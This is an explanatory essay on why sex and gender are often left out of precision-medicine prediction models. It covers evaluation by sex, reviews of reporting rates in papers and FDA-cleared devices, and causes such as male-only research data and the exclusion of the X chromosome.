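# Sex and Gender in Precision-Medicine Machine Learning: Why They Are Left Out and What Follows

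## What are sex and gender, and what does a medical prediction model do with them?

Precision medicine tailors prevention, diagnosis and treatment to a person's genes, environment and lifestyle. Much of this tailoring relies on prediction models, which use data about a patient to produce an estimated risk, a diagnosis or a recommendation. These models range from formulas simple enough to work out on paper to large neural networks. A patient's sex and gender affect which diseases the patient is likely to get, how those diseases appear and how well treatment works. Yet many models leave out sex, and almost none include a measure of gender. How much this matters varies considerably by disease, and in some cases leaving sex out is the better choice.

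### Sex and gender

Sex means biological characteristics. The US National Academies' consensus report *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) lists chromosomes, hormones, gonads, external genitalia and secondary sex characteristics. These are usually all typical of one sex, but not in everyone, and some can change over a lifetime. Health records tend to reduce them to one field with two values, M or F, which for most people is based on what someone observed at their birth.

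Gender means social roles, norms and relations, together with a person's own identity. According to *Gender and health* (2021), a short guide from the World Health Organization, gender affects which hazards people are exposed to, whether they seek care, whether they can get it, and how they fare in treatment.

Sex clearly affects the risk of autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. *RNA origin of sex-biased immunity* (Chang, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that four in five patients are women, and that in lupus women outnumber men nine to one. There is good evidence for a chromosomal cause, although social causes could in principle produce such a gap. People with Klinefelter's syndrome have two X chromosomes and a Y, and usually grow up as boys. The review *Long Non-Coding RNAs in Sjögren's Disease* (2024) reports that Sjögren's, another autoimmune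 disease, is more common among them, while women with Turner syndrome, who have a single X, have a lower risk of autoimmune disease. The risk therefore seems to rise with the number of X chromosomes, though hormones probably contribute too.

Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, is an example of how gender can affect health. It killed 1,771 men and 375 women in Great Britain in 2024, according to provisional figures in *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. The Executive attributes the difference to men's jobs building ships and fitting out buildings in the decades when industry used asbestos heavily.

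Both differences appear in a data set as a correlation between the M/F field and a disease, so a model trained on that data cannot tell whether the cause is biological, such as a chromosome, or social, such as a career in carpentry. This matters for mesothelioma, because a model given a woman's sex but not her occupation would underestimate her risk if she had worked with asbestos. Often both kinds of cause contribute. Men had more severe COVID-19 than women, and WHO attributes this partly to men having more of an enzyme that the virus binds to, and partly to habits such as smoking.

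### From patient records to a decision

Developers start from training data, the records of past patients for whom the answer is already known. For example, *A Multidimensional Data-Driven Hybrid Transformer Framework for Non-invasive Continuous Blood Pressure Prediction* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a cuffless blood-pressure monitor built from the records of intensive-care patients. The data contain 53,621 observations of 166 people. Each observation has eight input variables, the patient data that the model receives. Six are measurements derived from the heart's electrical signal and an optical pulse sensor, and the other two are age and body weight. Each observation also has a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here the label is the patient's measured arterial pressure.

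Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs lie close to the labels. The developers then try it on data they have held back. On 2,431 such samples the systolic estimates were on average 1.6 mmHg too low, with a standard deviation of about 6. (That probably flatters the model. The split did not keep patients apart, so the same person could appear in both the training and the test data.)

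A label is a record that may differ from the patient's true condition. In *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia*, Schmidt, Busch and colleagues (2026) examined 106,888 German air-rescue cases in which women and men gave the same average pain score. Half of the women received an opioid, compared with 57.1% of the men. Adjusting for case severity, injury and age removed much of that gap, but women's odds of receiving an opioid were still about 10% lower, for reasons that can't be determined from the data. If a developer used "received an opioid" as the label for severe pain, the model would rate women's pain as less severe than they report, and it would still score well on any test that used the same label.

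Many clinical models estimate a risk, unlike a blood-pressure monitor, which gives a measurement. The CHA2DS2-VASc score, for example, uses sex as one of its inputs to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, point out that filling in the sex field differently from how the score's developers defined it could change a decision about anti-clotting drugs. To turn a risk into a decision, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which a patient is to receive treatment, a test or priority. That choice requires a judgement, which training data cannot supply, about how bad it is to miss a case compared with treating someone who did not need it.

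### How researchers measure a model's errors

Ten invented patients are enough to show the main measures. A model has estimated each patient's risk of having heart disease, and the clinic sends everyone with an estimated risk above 50% for a further test.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Has the disease | Sent for test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Man 2 | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Man 3 | 55% | No | Yes |
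| Man 4 | 20% | No | No |
| Man 5 | 15% | No | No |
| Woman 1 | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Woman 2 | 40% | Yes | No |
| Woman 3 | 30% | No | No |
| Woman 4 | 10% | No | No |
| Woman 5 | 10% | No | No |

The base rate is how common the outcome is in a group. Here it is four in ten for both women and men.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model detects. Here it detects three of the four, so its sensitivity is 75%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, here 25%, so the two rates always add up to 100%.

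Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the disease above those who do not. The AUC, also known as the C-statistic, measures this as the share of all possible pairs of a sick patient and a healthy one in which the sick patient has the higher predicted risk. The table has 24 such pairs and the model ranks 23 correctly, so its AUC is 23/24, or 0.96. The exception is Woman 2, who is sick but ranks below Man 3, who is healthy. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

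Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rate at which the outcome occurs. The average predicted risk in the table is 40% and so is the observed rate, which makes the model well calibrated on average. (A fuller check would compare the two at each level of risk, and that takes far more than ten patients.)

The model's overall figures look excellent, but its sensitivity is 100% in men and 50% in women. Calculating the same measures separately for women and men in this way is called sex-disaggregated evaluation. It also shows that the average predicted risk is 50% for the men and 30% for the women, when the true rate is 40% in both, so the model overstates men's risk and understates women's. The AUC doesn't reveal either problem, because the model ranks patients perfectly within each sex and the AUC is therefore 1 for both. A developer who split only the AUC by sex would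 conclude that the model worked equally well for women and men, while the clinic went on missing half of the women with the disease. In this case, a threshold of 35% for women would catch Woman 2 without sending any healthy woman for a test.

All of these measures describe the model's errors, so finding out whether patients fare worse requires tracking their health over time. Woman 2 is harmed only if the clinic relies on the prediction, no doctor finds the disease some other way, and earlier treatment would have helped her.

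### The argument that most algorithms ignore sex and gender

Cirillo, Catuara-Solarz and colleagues (2020), in *Sex and gender differences and biases in artificial intelligence for biomedicine*, framed the subject in the way that is now usual. They argue that precision medicine depends on understanding how individuals differ, and that sex and gender account for differences in risk factors, age of onset, symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment. Yet most biomedical algorithms are designed without regard to either, and most of the technologies in use cannot detect bias. They say this will lead to worse predictions, mistakes and discriminatory outcomes.

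Cirillo and colleagues describe more than one way for this to happen. Training data may contain too few women. In one study of digital measures for Parkinson's disease, only 18.6% of the participants were women. A model trained on such a group might recognise rigidity, which is more common in male patients, better than involuntary movements and depression, which are more common in female patients. The labels may also be biased. Doctors learn to recognise the pattern of heart attack that is more common in men and so under-diagnose coronary disease in women, and a model trained on diagnosed cases could do the same. Cirillo and colleagues also disagree with the common remedy of deleting sex, and everything correlated with it, from the data to make a model fairer. They argue that if a disease really is more common in one sex, patterns that hold for the majority in the data may fail for everyone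 else, and the deletion makes the outcome less fair.

They therefore distinguish two things that are usually both called "bias". A desirable bias takes account of real differences to fit care to the patient. Autism is one of their examples. Its signs in social communication differ between girls and boys in ways that change with age, and separate diagnostic criteria could help clinicians recognise it. An undesirable bias is a distinction that is unintended or unnecessary, or that rests on thin or skewed evidence. More women than men are diagnosed with depression, but this may be partly because the clinical scales measure symptoms that women show more often. If so, a model that used sex to raise every woman's estimated risk of depression would repeat the flaw in those scales.

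On this account, the two kinds of bias differ in their effect on patients' wellbeing and access to care. The distinction is useful, but it is hard to apply from a data set alone. The depression model would contain the same numbers whether the excess among women was real or came from the scales. Telling which is true requires outside evidence about the disease and how clinicians measure it.

The claim about "the majority" of algorithms has less evidence behind it than its later use suggests. The 2020 article is a narrative review, which selects literature to illustrate an argument. It counts no models and states that no data sets were generated or analysed. It also mostly infers the harms from skewed data, without comparing models' errors in women and in men across the field. *Accounting for diversity in AI for medicine* (Fosch-Villaronga, Drukarch and colleagues, 2022) then states as fact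 that most algorithms deployed in healthcare do not consider gender and sex, but cites only the 2020 review, which offered an informed impression. The claim may well be correct, but only a count of models can establish that.

### Four kinds of omission

Any such count has to settle first what "ignoring sex and gender" means. It can mean four things, and they call for different remedies.

- The data contain no record of sex. Nobody can then give it to the model or check the results by it, and the only cure is better data.
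- The data contain sex, but the model does not take it as an input. This may be an oversight or a deliberate choice. Other inputs, such as height, may act as proxies and carry part of the same information.
- The developers do not report performance by sex. This happens with models that take sex as an input as well as with those that do not.
- The data contain no measure of gender, or confuse it with sex. At one large American hospital group, a study cited in *When algorithms infer gender* (2025) found legal sex on file for every patient, but gender identity or sex assigned at birth for only a fifth. Confusion is also easy to find: Deb and colleagues came across clinical calculators, among them a widely known score for sleep apnoea, with a field labelled "gender" whose two options are male and female.

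The blood-pressure monitor has three of the four at once. The source database held an M/F field, but Ma and colleagues did not use it as an input or evaluate performance by sex, and the database had no information on gender identity. They disclose all this and warn against reading their overall results as evidence that the model works equally well in both sexes. The table they used to train the model no longer had sex labels. To describe their patients, they had to trace the observations back to the source database, mostly by matching combinations of age and weight. They found that men made up 63% of the patients but 81% of the observations. They could also have used this link to split the test results by sex, but they used it only to describe who was in the data.

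## How often are sex and gender left out?

Many papers on medical machine learning do not state how many patients were women, and very few compare a model's performance in women and in men. Leaving sex out of the inputs may be much less common. In a review of models for cardiovascular disease, practically every model that could use sex did so. Hardly any researchers seem to measure gender, though few reviews have looked for it. Most of these figures cover only one disease or specialty each, so they do not give a rate for medicine as a whole.

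### Papers that do not state the patients' sex

Otokiti, Shih and Williams (2025), in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, made the widest count. They searched six databases for models whose output a clinician would use directly in caring for patients, and included 390 studies from cardiology, neurology, respiratory medicine and other fields. In 124 of them (31%), the authors gave no figures for the gender of the patients in the training data. American studies did somewhat better, with 16 of 70 (23%) giving none. (The rows of the results table add up to 396 studies, not 390, which makes little difference to the percentages.)

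Some specialties report sex less often. The review *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (2026) covers 268 studies of AI for eye disease that appeared in PubMed between June 2020 and June 2023. More than half of them, 146, did not report the patients' sex.

The rate was also high in rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease of the joints. For *Sex bias consideration in healthcare machine-learning research*, Talwar, Turner and colleagues (2025) searched PubMed and EMBASE for English-language papers from January 2018 to November 2023 that developed models to predict clinical outcomes in the disease. At full-text review, they excluded 40 papers that did not report the sex of any participants with arthritis and two more in which all the participants were women. They kept 52. If the 40 otherwise qualified, about 43% of the papers in this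 field did not state the patients' sex.

Clinical trials routinely report participants' sex or gender. *Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials* reports that 98.8% of a random sample of 632 trial articles included this information in a table of participants.

The data behind these papers may still have included a record of sex. Hospitals nearly always record it, but researchers may drop it when they prepare a data set, as happened with the blood-pressure monitor, or use it without mentioning it. The share of data sets with no record of sex at all is therefore probably well below 31%. Either way, a doctor deciding whether to trust a model can't tell from the paper whether it was trained on data from women, men or both.

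### Models that do not take sex as an input

Cardiovascular disease is the only field here with a direct count of model inputs. In *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence Models for Time-to-Event Outcome*, Teshale, Htun and colleagues (2024) searched five databases up to December 2023 for models that estimate how long a person will go before a heart attack, stroke or similar event. Of the 33 studies they found, 31 used sex as an input. Two studies covered only women or only men, so apparently every study that could use sex as an input did.

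Teshale and colleagues report that 80% of the studies overlooked "gender-stratified prediction", meaning that only six of the 31 made predictions separately for women and men. The other 25 still gave the model the M/F field along with the other inputs. That can be a reasonable choice, since the most common type of model in the review, the random survival forest, can learn on its own that a risk factor matters more in one sex. Only separate results for women and men could show whether it did so and whether it worked equally well for both.

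A model can also use sex and still leave out what is specific to women. The 2019 review *Cardiovascular risk prediction models for women in the general population* covers 160 models developed for women. Only two included risk factors specific to women. One used menopause, and the other used menstrual irregularity, age at first birth, stillbirths, miscarriages and breastfeeding. The other 158 were separate formulas for women, but they used only risk factors that apply to both sexes, such as cholesterol. The protocol for a new review, *Cardiovascular risk prediction models for women*, came out in 2026. The review, which has no results yet, will also cover machine learning and look for factors such as pre-eclampsia and diabetes in pregnancy.

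### Studies that do not check performance by sex

Very few research papers report model performance separately for each sex. Talwar and colleagues scored 52 arthritis papers on five kinds of sex bias and counted how many acknowledged each.

| Kind of bias | What it means | Papers acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | One sex dominates the data the model learns from, so it may work differently for women and men | 0 of 52 |
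| Test data | One sex dominates the data used to judge the model, so the overall score may mislead | 0 of 52 |
| Input variables | A measurement differs between the sexes, or is more informative in one, among people with the same disease status | 1 of 52 |
| Output variables | The same problem in the label | 6 of 52 |
| Analysis | Nobody splits the results by sex, which can hide a difference | 3 of 52 |

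The standard was not demanding. For input variables, output variables and analysis, a paper earned its point by reporting whether something differed by sex, even if it found no difference. The one paper with a point for input variables had tested three markers of bone disease and found no difference. Even so, 42 of the 52 papers acknowledged no possible sex bias, and none tried to correct one. The papers' scores for general quality did not correlate with their scores for sex bias. Guidelines on reporting sex and gender in research had existed since 2016, before any of these papers appeared.

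Doctors often measure the activity of rheumatoid arthritis with a score that includes the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation. Three of the six papers on output variables mentioned that this rate differs between women and men at the start of treatment, and two of those suggested that women are less likely to count as being in remission when doctors use it. A model that uses "remission" as its label could then understate how well women respond to a drug, just as the label "received an opioid" would understate their pain.

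The three papers that did split their results by sex found no clear difference, but they had little chance of finding one. Bai and colleagues, who built a model to diagnose the disease, gave the share of men among its correct and incorrect diagnoses. Talwar and colleagues object that this does not show whether the model is equally accurate for women and men, but the counts they quote are enough to work it out. The model detected the disease in 72 of the 78 men who had it (92%) and 16 of the 19 women (84%). One more correct diagnosis would have raised the women's figure to 89%, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Morales-Ivorra and colleagues used heat images to detect inflamed joints and reported an AUC of 0.83 in 29 men and 0.77 in 117 women. They called these results similar without testing the difference, and the men's result was compatible with anything from 0.67 to 0.99. Kalweit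 and colleagues did test the difference. Their model for sorting patients into categories was more accurate for men and their model for estimating a disease score was more accurate for women, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The papers' failure to discuss their training data is easier to excuse, because on average 74% of participants were women, close to the 70% among people with the disease worldwide. Talwar and colleagues think most researchers saw this as representative. Still, there was less data on men, so predictions for them may be less reliable. The exception was Bai and colleagues' data set, in which only 17% of the arthritis patients were women. That paper did not discuss the possible effect on its predictions either.

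These results also probably make the field look better than it is, because the 40 papers that Talwar and colleagues excluded did not report who was in the data and so are unlikely to have considered sex bias. If none of them did, the share of papers that did not consider it rises from 81% to 89%, and the share that checked performance by sex falls from 6% to 3%.

Other fields have similar rates. For *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026) searched six databases up to February 2026 and included 121 studies. Palliative care aims to relieve suffering in people with serious illness. They judged that eight studies dealt fully with equity, meaning that the researchers either reported performance by demographic group or took steps to reduce bias. Another eight did so in part, and 105 did not. Equity here covers race, age, income and other characteristics as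 well as sex, and three of the eight that dealt with it fully compared only other groups, such as speakers of different languages. The other five gave results by sex, and one of the partial studies reported AUC by sex, so six of the 121 studies (5%) had any result by sex.

Two-thirds of the palliative-care models had never gone beyond testing on the developers' own data. Even among the 21 studies Zaidi and colleagues list in which a model reached prospective use or a clinical workflow, only one reported performance by sex. In heart failure, Straw and colleagues (2024) found that three of 60 papers noted sex differences in performance. By comparison, about 40% of the cardiovascular trial articles analysed their main outcomes by sex or gender.

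### What manufacturers disclose about cleared devices

Devices on the market affect patients more directly than research models, which are often published but never used in care. In the United States, most devices need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency had cleared 1,357 devices that use AI by December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). The agency publishes a summary of the evidence for most of them, and several teams have searched these summaries for information about sex.

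In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Where the manufacturer had reported a clinical study, they looked for information on sex subgroups. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test to 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, checking whether the manufacturer had reported performance separately by sex. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) searched the summaries for 2024 for any data on patients' sex. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* (2021) cites an older count by the health news outlet STAT.

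| Count by | Devices | What they looked for | Number with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAT | 161 approved 2012–2020 | Breakdown of the study population by gender | 13 (8%) |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 cleared 1995–July 2023 | Performance reported by sex | 49 (7%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 505 with a clinical study, listed by August 2024 | Any information on sex subgroups | 145 (29%) |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 authorised in 2024 | Any data on patients' sex | 73 (43%) |

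The rates differ largely because the studies measured different things. Only Lin and colleagues counted sex-disaggregated evaluation, and they found it for one device in 14. "Information on sex subgroups" may mean only the number of women and men who took part. Windecker and colleagues also excluded from their denominator the 398 devices whose manufacturers reported no clinical study or did not mention whether there was one. Their 145 devices make up 16% of all 903.

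Separate results for women and men are often missing because manufacturers report little about performance at all. Lin and colleagues found a sensitivity figure, for any group of patients, for only 166 of the 691 devices. A manufacturer that publishes no overall result is unlikely to publish one for women.

These counts measure what manufacturers disclose to the public, and some may have run tests by sex that the summaries leave out. Journal articles sometimes supply the missing information. *Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis and Management of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 devices for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, most of which measure the volume of brain structures. It found the patients' sex in most of the journal articles but in fewer than half of the FDA summaries. HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic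 Data Transparency Found in Evidence Supporting FDA-Authorized AI Devices* gives figures from the same team's *JAMA* letter. FDA summaries described the training data for ten devices, and four of those descriptions included sex. Journal articles described the validation data (used to check the finished model) for ten devices, and seven of those descriptions included sex. For 12 of the 24 devices, the team found no information on the data sets in either the summaries or the articles.

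Disclosure has improved. Lin and colleagues compared devices cleared before 2021 with those cleared from 2021 onwards, when the FDA called for more transparency and closer monitoring of bias. Manufacturers had reported performance for at least one demographic subgroup, such as sex, age or race, for 11 of the 437 earlier devices (2.5%) and 49 of the 254 later ones (19%). This is fairly good evidence of a change, because one team applied the same criteria to both periods. The rise from STAT's 8% to the 43% that Almarie and colleagues found for 2024 also suggests improvement, but the two counts used different methods and neither concerns performance.

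The evidence of a trend is weaker for research papers. All six palliative-care studies that reported results by sex date from 2022 or later, but more than two-thirds of the 121 studies appeared from 2021 onwards, so six is too few to rule out chance.

### Gender

Most of these reviewers could not count measures of gender because the papers did not separate it from sex. Talwar and colleagues found the terms so unclear that they assumed every paper meant biological sex. Teshale and colleagues had the same problem and used "gender" for both. Lin and colleagues put "gender or sex" in a single category. So most of the studies that Otokiti and colleagues counted as giving gender data, 69% of the total, probably only reported how many participants were male and female.

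One review, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Adolescents' Mental Health Care* (2025), looked for gender separately from sex. Gender matters in this field because it affects how young people cope with distress and how their symptoms show. Nearly three-quarters of the studies reported the adolescents' sex, but none examined any indicator related to gender, for the patients or for the professionals treating them. This fits the view that almost no models measure gender, but it is weak evidence for a claim about medicine in general.

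Developers are open to using social data. In 20 of the 33 cardiovascular studies, they considered at least one social factor as a possible input. The most common were race or ethnicity, education and income, which may partly reflect a person's social position but do not measure gender.

### Models that may not need sex

Some omissions are reasonable, because most of these denominators include models for which sex may be irrelevant. The devices that Lin and colleagues examined include the Accelerate Pheno System, which identifies microbes in a patient's blood and tests which antibiotics work against them. The result of that test has no obvious connection with the patient's sex. The same list includes whole families of hospital scanners. About three-quarters of cleared devices are in radiology, where a model usually works from an image and may gain nothing from an M/F field. Its accuracy could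 still differ between women and men, for instance because their anatomy differs, so performance by sex is worth checking even when sex isn't useful as an input.

Rheumatoid arthritis is a fairer test because the sexes are known to differ, which is partly why Talwar and colleagues chose it. The disease is about three times as common in women, who also report worse symptoms and tend to benefit less from treatment. It is therefore hard to argue that sex was irrelevant in the 49 papers that did not check performance by sex.

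Deb and colleagues found that 84 of 821 tools on MDCalc, a popular website for the simple calculators that doctors use every day, take sex or gender as an input. Some of the other 737 may well be worse for leaving it out, but many, such as scales for rating how conscious a patient is, have no evident need for it.

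## Why do developers leave them out?

Many developers train models on data from biologists and clinical researchers who often studied only males, did not record sex or dropped the sex chromosomes from the analysis. These omissions are well documented, including in the researchers' own published explanations. The developers' own choices, such as whether to use sex as an input or check a model's errors by sex, are harder to explain because outsiders mostly have to infer the reasons from what developers publish and what they stand to gain. On that evidence, a lack of incentive to check looks like a better explanation than a belief that ignoring sex is fair.

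### Data that came mostly from males

For much of the twentieth century, researchers tested drugs mainly on men. *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* (Zaaijer and Groen, 2026) lists the usual justifications: possible harm to a fetus, interactions with contraceptives, and the variation that women's hormonal cycles might add to the results. US policy began to oppose this exclusion in 1993.

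Biologists had the same worry about female animals. Woitowich, Beery and Woodruff (2020), in *A 10-year follow-up study of sex inclusion in the biological sciences*, examined 720 articles from 2019 and compared the results with a similar survey from 2009. The share of studies that used both sexes rose from 28% to 49%. In pharmacology, however, the ratio of male to female subjects rose slightly, from 5:1 to 5.8:1. Only 30 of the 720 articles gave any reason for studying one sex or for not comparing the two. In eight of them, researchers wrote that using both sexes could make the results more variable, a belief that Woitowich and colleagues call erroneous.

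In some fields the imbalance has grown. *Consideration of sex as a biological variable in diabetes research* reports that among single-sex animal studies, the share using only males rose from 71.7% in 1999 to 87.3% in 2019.

*The male default prevails in biomedical research* (Swift-Gallant, Galea and Cahill, 2026) gives the most recent count, covering 513 articles that *Nature* published in 2025. One hundred of them used a single sex throughout. Among those that studied matters affecting both sexes, 48 were male-only and 24 were female-only. The overall split was closer, at 54 to 46, because 22 of the female-only studies were about conditions specific to females, such as ovarian disorders, while only six of the male-only studies were about conditions specific to males. Some of the researchers had a practical reason for using one sex. One group used male rodents because kidney disease is more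 severe in males, which makes an effect easier to see.

Women are now much better represented in clinical trials, but this varies by disease. *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023* (Rivera, Magalong and colleagues, 2025) found that women made up 41% of the 1.4 million participants in 1,079 trials, with no significant change over the period. Zaaijer and Groen found that women's enrolment matched or exceeded their share of patients in two-thirds of the trials behind new drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2023, but fell short in eight of the 11 cardiovascular trials.

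| Condition | Women among patients | Women among trial participants | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome (heart attack and unstable angina) | 34% | 22% | Rivera and colleagues |
| Coronary heart disease | 43% | 31% | Rivera and colleagues |
| Stroke | 57% | 36% | Rivera and colleagues |
| Plaque psoriasis | 54% | 30% | Zaaijer and Groen |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 71% | 80% | Zaaijer and Groen |
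| Migraine | 69% | 84–89% | Zaaijer and Groen |

The comparison is rough because women's share of patients depends on who gets a diagnosis. If doctors miss heart disease in women, the true shortfall is larger than the table shows.

According to FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025*, women made up 45% of participants in trials of newly approved drugs for heart, blood, kidney and endocrine diseases, and 55% in trials for autoimmune, inflammatory and lung diseases. (The report also gives 36% for cancer, but its own table of trials works out at about 56%, or 45% without one large breast-cancer trial.)

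A developer who trains a model on heart-attack trials therefore has data on too few women. But the male default can't be the main reason developers ignore sex, because they also ignore it when they have plenty of data on women. Most participants in the arthritis papers were women, for example, but hardly any of those papers split their results by sex.

### Missing sex labels

Developers who build models from molecular data often have no sex labels to include. Gene-expression data, for example, record how active each gene is in a sample of tissue or cells, and researchers share them in public archives. *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data* (Flynn, Chang and Altman, 2021) examined 330,508 human samples measured with microarrays, a common technology, and found no sex label for 70.7% of them.

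Some recorded sex labels are wrong. Flynn and colleagues trained a model to infer sex from the activity of genes on the X and Y chromosomes, and its prediction matched the recorded label for about 92% of held-out microarray samples. Some of the mismatches were the model's mistakes, but the researchers estimate that 2–5% of labels are wrong. About half of the mixed-sex human studies they could test had at least one sample that was very probably mislabelled.

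The correct sex label is unclear for cell lines, which laboratories grow from one donor's cells and may keep for decades. In 37.8% of the samples from male donors' cell lines, gene activity looked female, probably because male cells often lose their Y chromosome as they multiply in the laboratory. If so, labeling those samples male would be misleading about the cells, even though it correctly describes the donor.

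Missing sex labels are a well-documented obstacle, but developers can partly work around it. Flynn and colleagues have published inferred sex labels for human and mouse samples, and found the human samples fairly balanced overall (52.1% female). The problem doesn't arise for most models built from hospital records, because those records nearly always include sex.

### Why geneticists drop the X chromosome

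In a genome-wide association study, researchers look for places in the DNA where people with a disease tend to differ from people without it. At each of a very large number of places, they count each person's copies of a particular variant and test whether the count is associated with the disease. Developers can then add up the effects of many variants to make a polygenic score, a model that predicts inherited risk. If the study skipped a chromosome, the score can't include its variants.

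Most genome-wide association studies leave out the X chromosome. *Eight quick tips for including chromosome X in genome-wide association studies* (Bellavance, Wang and Gagliano Taliun, 2024) cites two surveys, which found that 33% of studies from 2010 and 2011 tested variants on the X and 25% of 136 publications from 2021 reported results for it. *Genetic correlations of alcohol consumption and alcohol use disorder* reports that only 3% included the Y chromosome.

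The X causes difficulties at each stage of the work:

1. **Measurement.** The standard DNA chips cover the X less well than other chromosomes, and so does the software that fills in the variants a chip did not measure. More of the data is therefore of poor quality.
2. **Quality checks.** The usual checks assume that everyone has two copies of each chromosome. One of them, the Hardy–Weinberg test, compares how many people have zero, one and two copies of a variant with the numbers expected from how common it is. Most men have only one X, so good data from men can fail. The researchers have to run the test in women only, and treat it as an error if a man appears to have two different versions of the same variant. They also have to separate out the two tips of the X, which match the Y and behave like an ordinary pair of chromosomes.
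3. **Counting.** A woman can have zero, one or two copies of a variant on the X, and a man can have zero or one. The researchers must decide whether a man's single copy counts as one or two, and the right answer depends on the gene.
4. **Later use.** Several popular programs that take the results of these studies as their input ignore the X, so researchers who did the extra work may find no use for it.

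The third difficulty is the hardest because it comes from biology. No single rule for counting a man's copy of a variant is right for the whole X chromosome. Each of a woman's cells switches off most of one X, more or less at random. Suppose one active copy of a variant raises blood pressure by 2 mmHg, so that a man with the variant gains 2 mmHg. A woman with one copy has it active in about half of her cells and gains about 1 mmHg, and a woman with two copies gains 2 mmHg, the same as the man. The man's copy should therefore count as two. But Fu, Kenttämies and colleagues (2025) report in *Role of X chromosome and dosage-compensation mechanisms in complex trait genetics* that as many as a quarter of the genes on the X stay partly active on the copy that is switched off. If a gene stayed fully active on both, a woman with two copies of the variant would gain 4 mmHg, and the man's copy should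 count as one.

Geneticists who do this work have documented these reasons well, but the reasons explain less than they used to because most of the software can now handle the X. Andrew Paterson, who worked on the second survey, told Kylee Spencer of *The American Journal of Human Genetics* that analysis of the X "has gotten worse". He also said that he had not fully understood some of the biology of the sex chromosomes and suspected that others hadn't either. Unfamiliarity and habit probably now matter as much as the technical problems.

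Leaving out the X chromosome probably makes the average polygenic score only slightly less accurate. Fu and colleagues studied 48 traits in 343,695 people and found that the X contributed about 3% as much to inherited differences as all the non-sex chromosomes combined. Leaving it out could matter more for particular diseases. Parkinson's is about 1.5 times as common in men as in women, but according to *X chromosome-wide association studies in neurological disorders* (Step, Leal and colleagues, 2025), the first study to search the whole X for variants linked to the disease was published only in 2021 and found two.

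A study can leave out the X chromosome and still account for sex. Geneticists commonly adjust their results for sex, and a developer can add the M/F field to a polygenic score that includes no variants from the X chromosome.

### Small samples and the expectation of no difference

Splitting a small data set by sex gives noisy results. Biologists wrote in one of the *Nature* papers that they did not analyze the sexes separately "due to low sample size". Developers face the same problem. The arthritis study, for example, had heat images of only 29 men.

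The worry is justified, because researchers who look for sex differences in noisy data can easily report ones that aren't there. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 recent studies whose titles claimed an effect that depended on sex or gender. Fewer than a quarter presented statistical evidence that fitted the claim. A developer who declines to split a small data set by sex may be using good judgement.

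But pooling can also hide a real difference. In the main trial of lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, patients who took the drug declined 27% more slowly overall. Swift-Gallant and colleagues cite a later analysis of the same trial in which the drug slowed decline by 43% in men and 12% in women. That gap could have been due to chance, though the later analysis concluded it was probably real.

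Researchers surveyed for *Developing the evidence-base to inform policy on inclusive research design* also worried that studying both sexes would be more expensive and require more animals, although better statistical methods can avoid the need for extra animals. Developers who work with existing records don't have this expense, so cost affects them only by shaping the data available to them.

Small samples can explain why a developer did not report performance by sex, but not why so many papers do not even state how many patients were women, which takes one line.

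Other researchers expected no difference. One group in *Nature* wrote that "we did not predict differences in our results based on sex", and so did not analyse females and males separately. This reasoning is circular unless somebody has already checked for a difference, and few researchers say that they have. Among the 720 articles from 2019, Woitowich and colleagues found only two in which researchers said they had pooled the sexes because they had found no difference. A developer who searches this literature for reasons to include sex may find none, even for a disease where it matters. Biologists' omissions could plausibly lead to developers' omissions in this way, but this is an inference.

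### The belief that ignoring sex is fair

Computer scientists use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the idea that a model cannot discriminate by sex if it never receives sex as an input. The idea doesn't hold when other inputs, such as height, indicate the patient's sex, but a developer might believe it because blind marking of exams works in a similar way. An examiner who doesn't know who wrote an answer can't favour anyone. The method is also easy to apply, since the developer only has to delete a column, and easy to demonstrate to an outsider.

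Some biologists seem to equate ignoring sex with being unbiased. One of the *Nature* papers that Swift-Gallant and colleagues quote describes its animals as "used unbiased to sex", which apparently means that the researchers paid no attention to the animals' sex.

There is less reason to think that this belief leads medical developers to leave sex out. If it were common, some of the developers in Teshale and colleagues' review of cardiovascular models would have removed sex from their inputs, but apparently none did. The belief may have more influence where models are used to allocate scarce care, because fairness is more obviously at stake.

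### Pooled accuracy and redundant inputs

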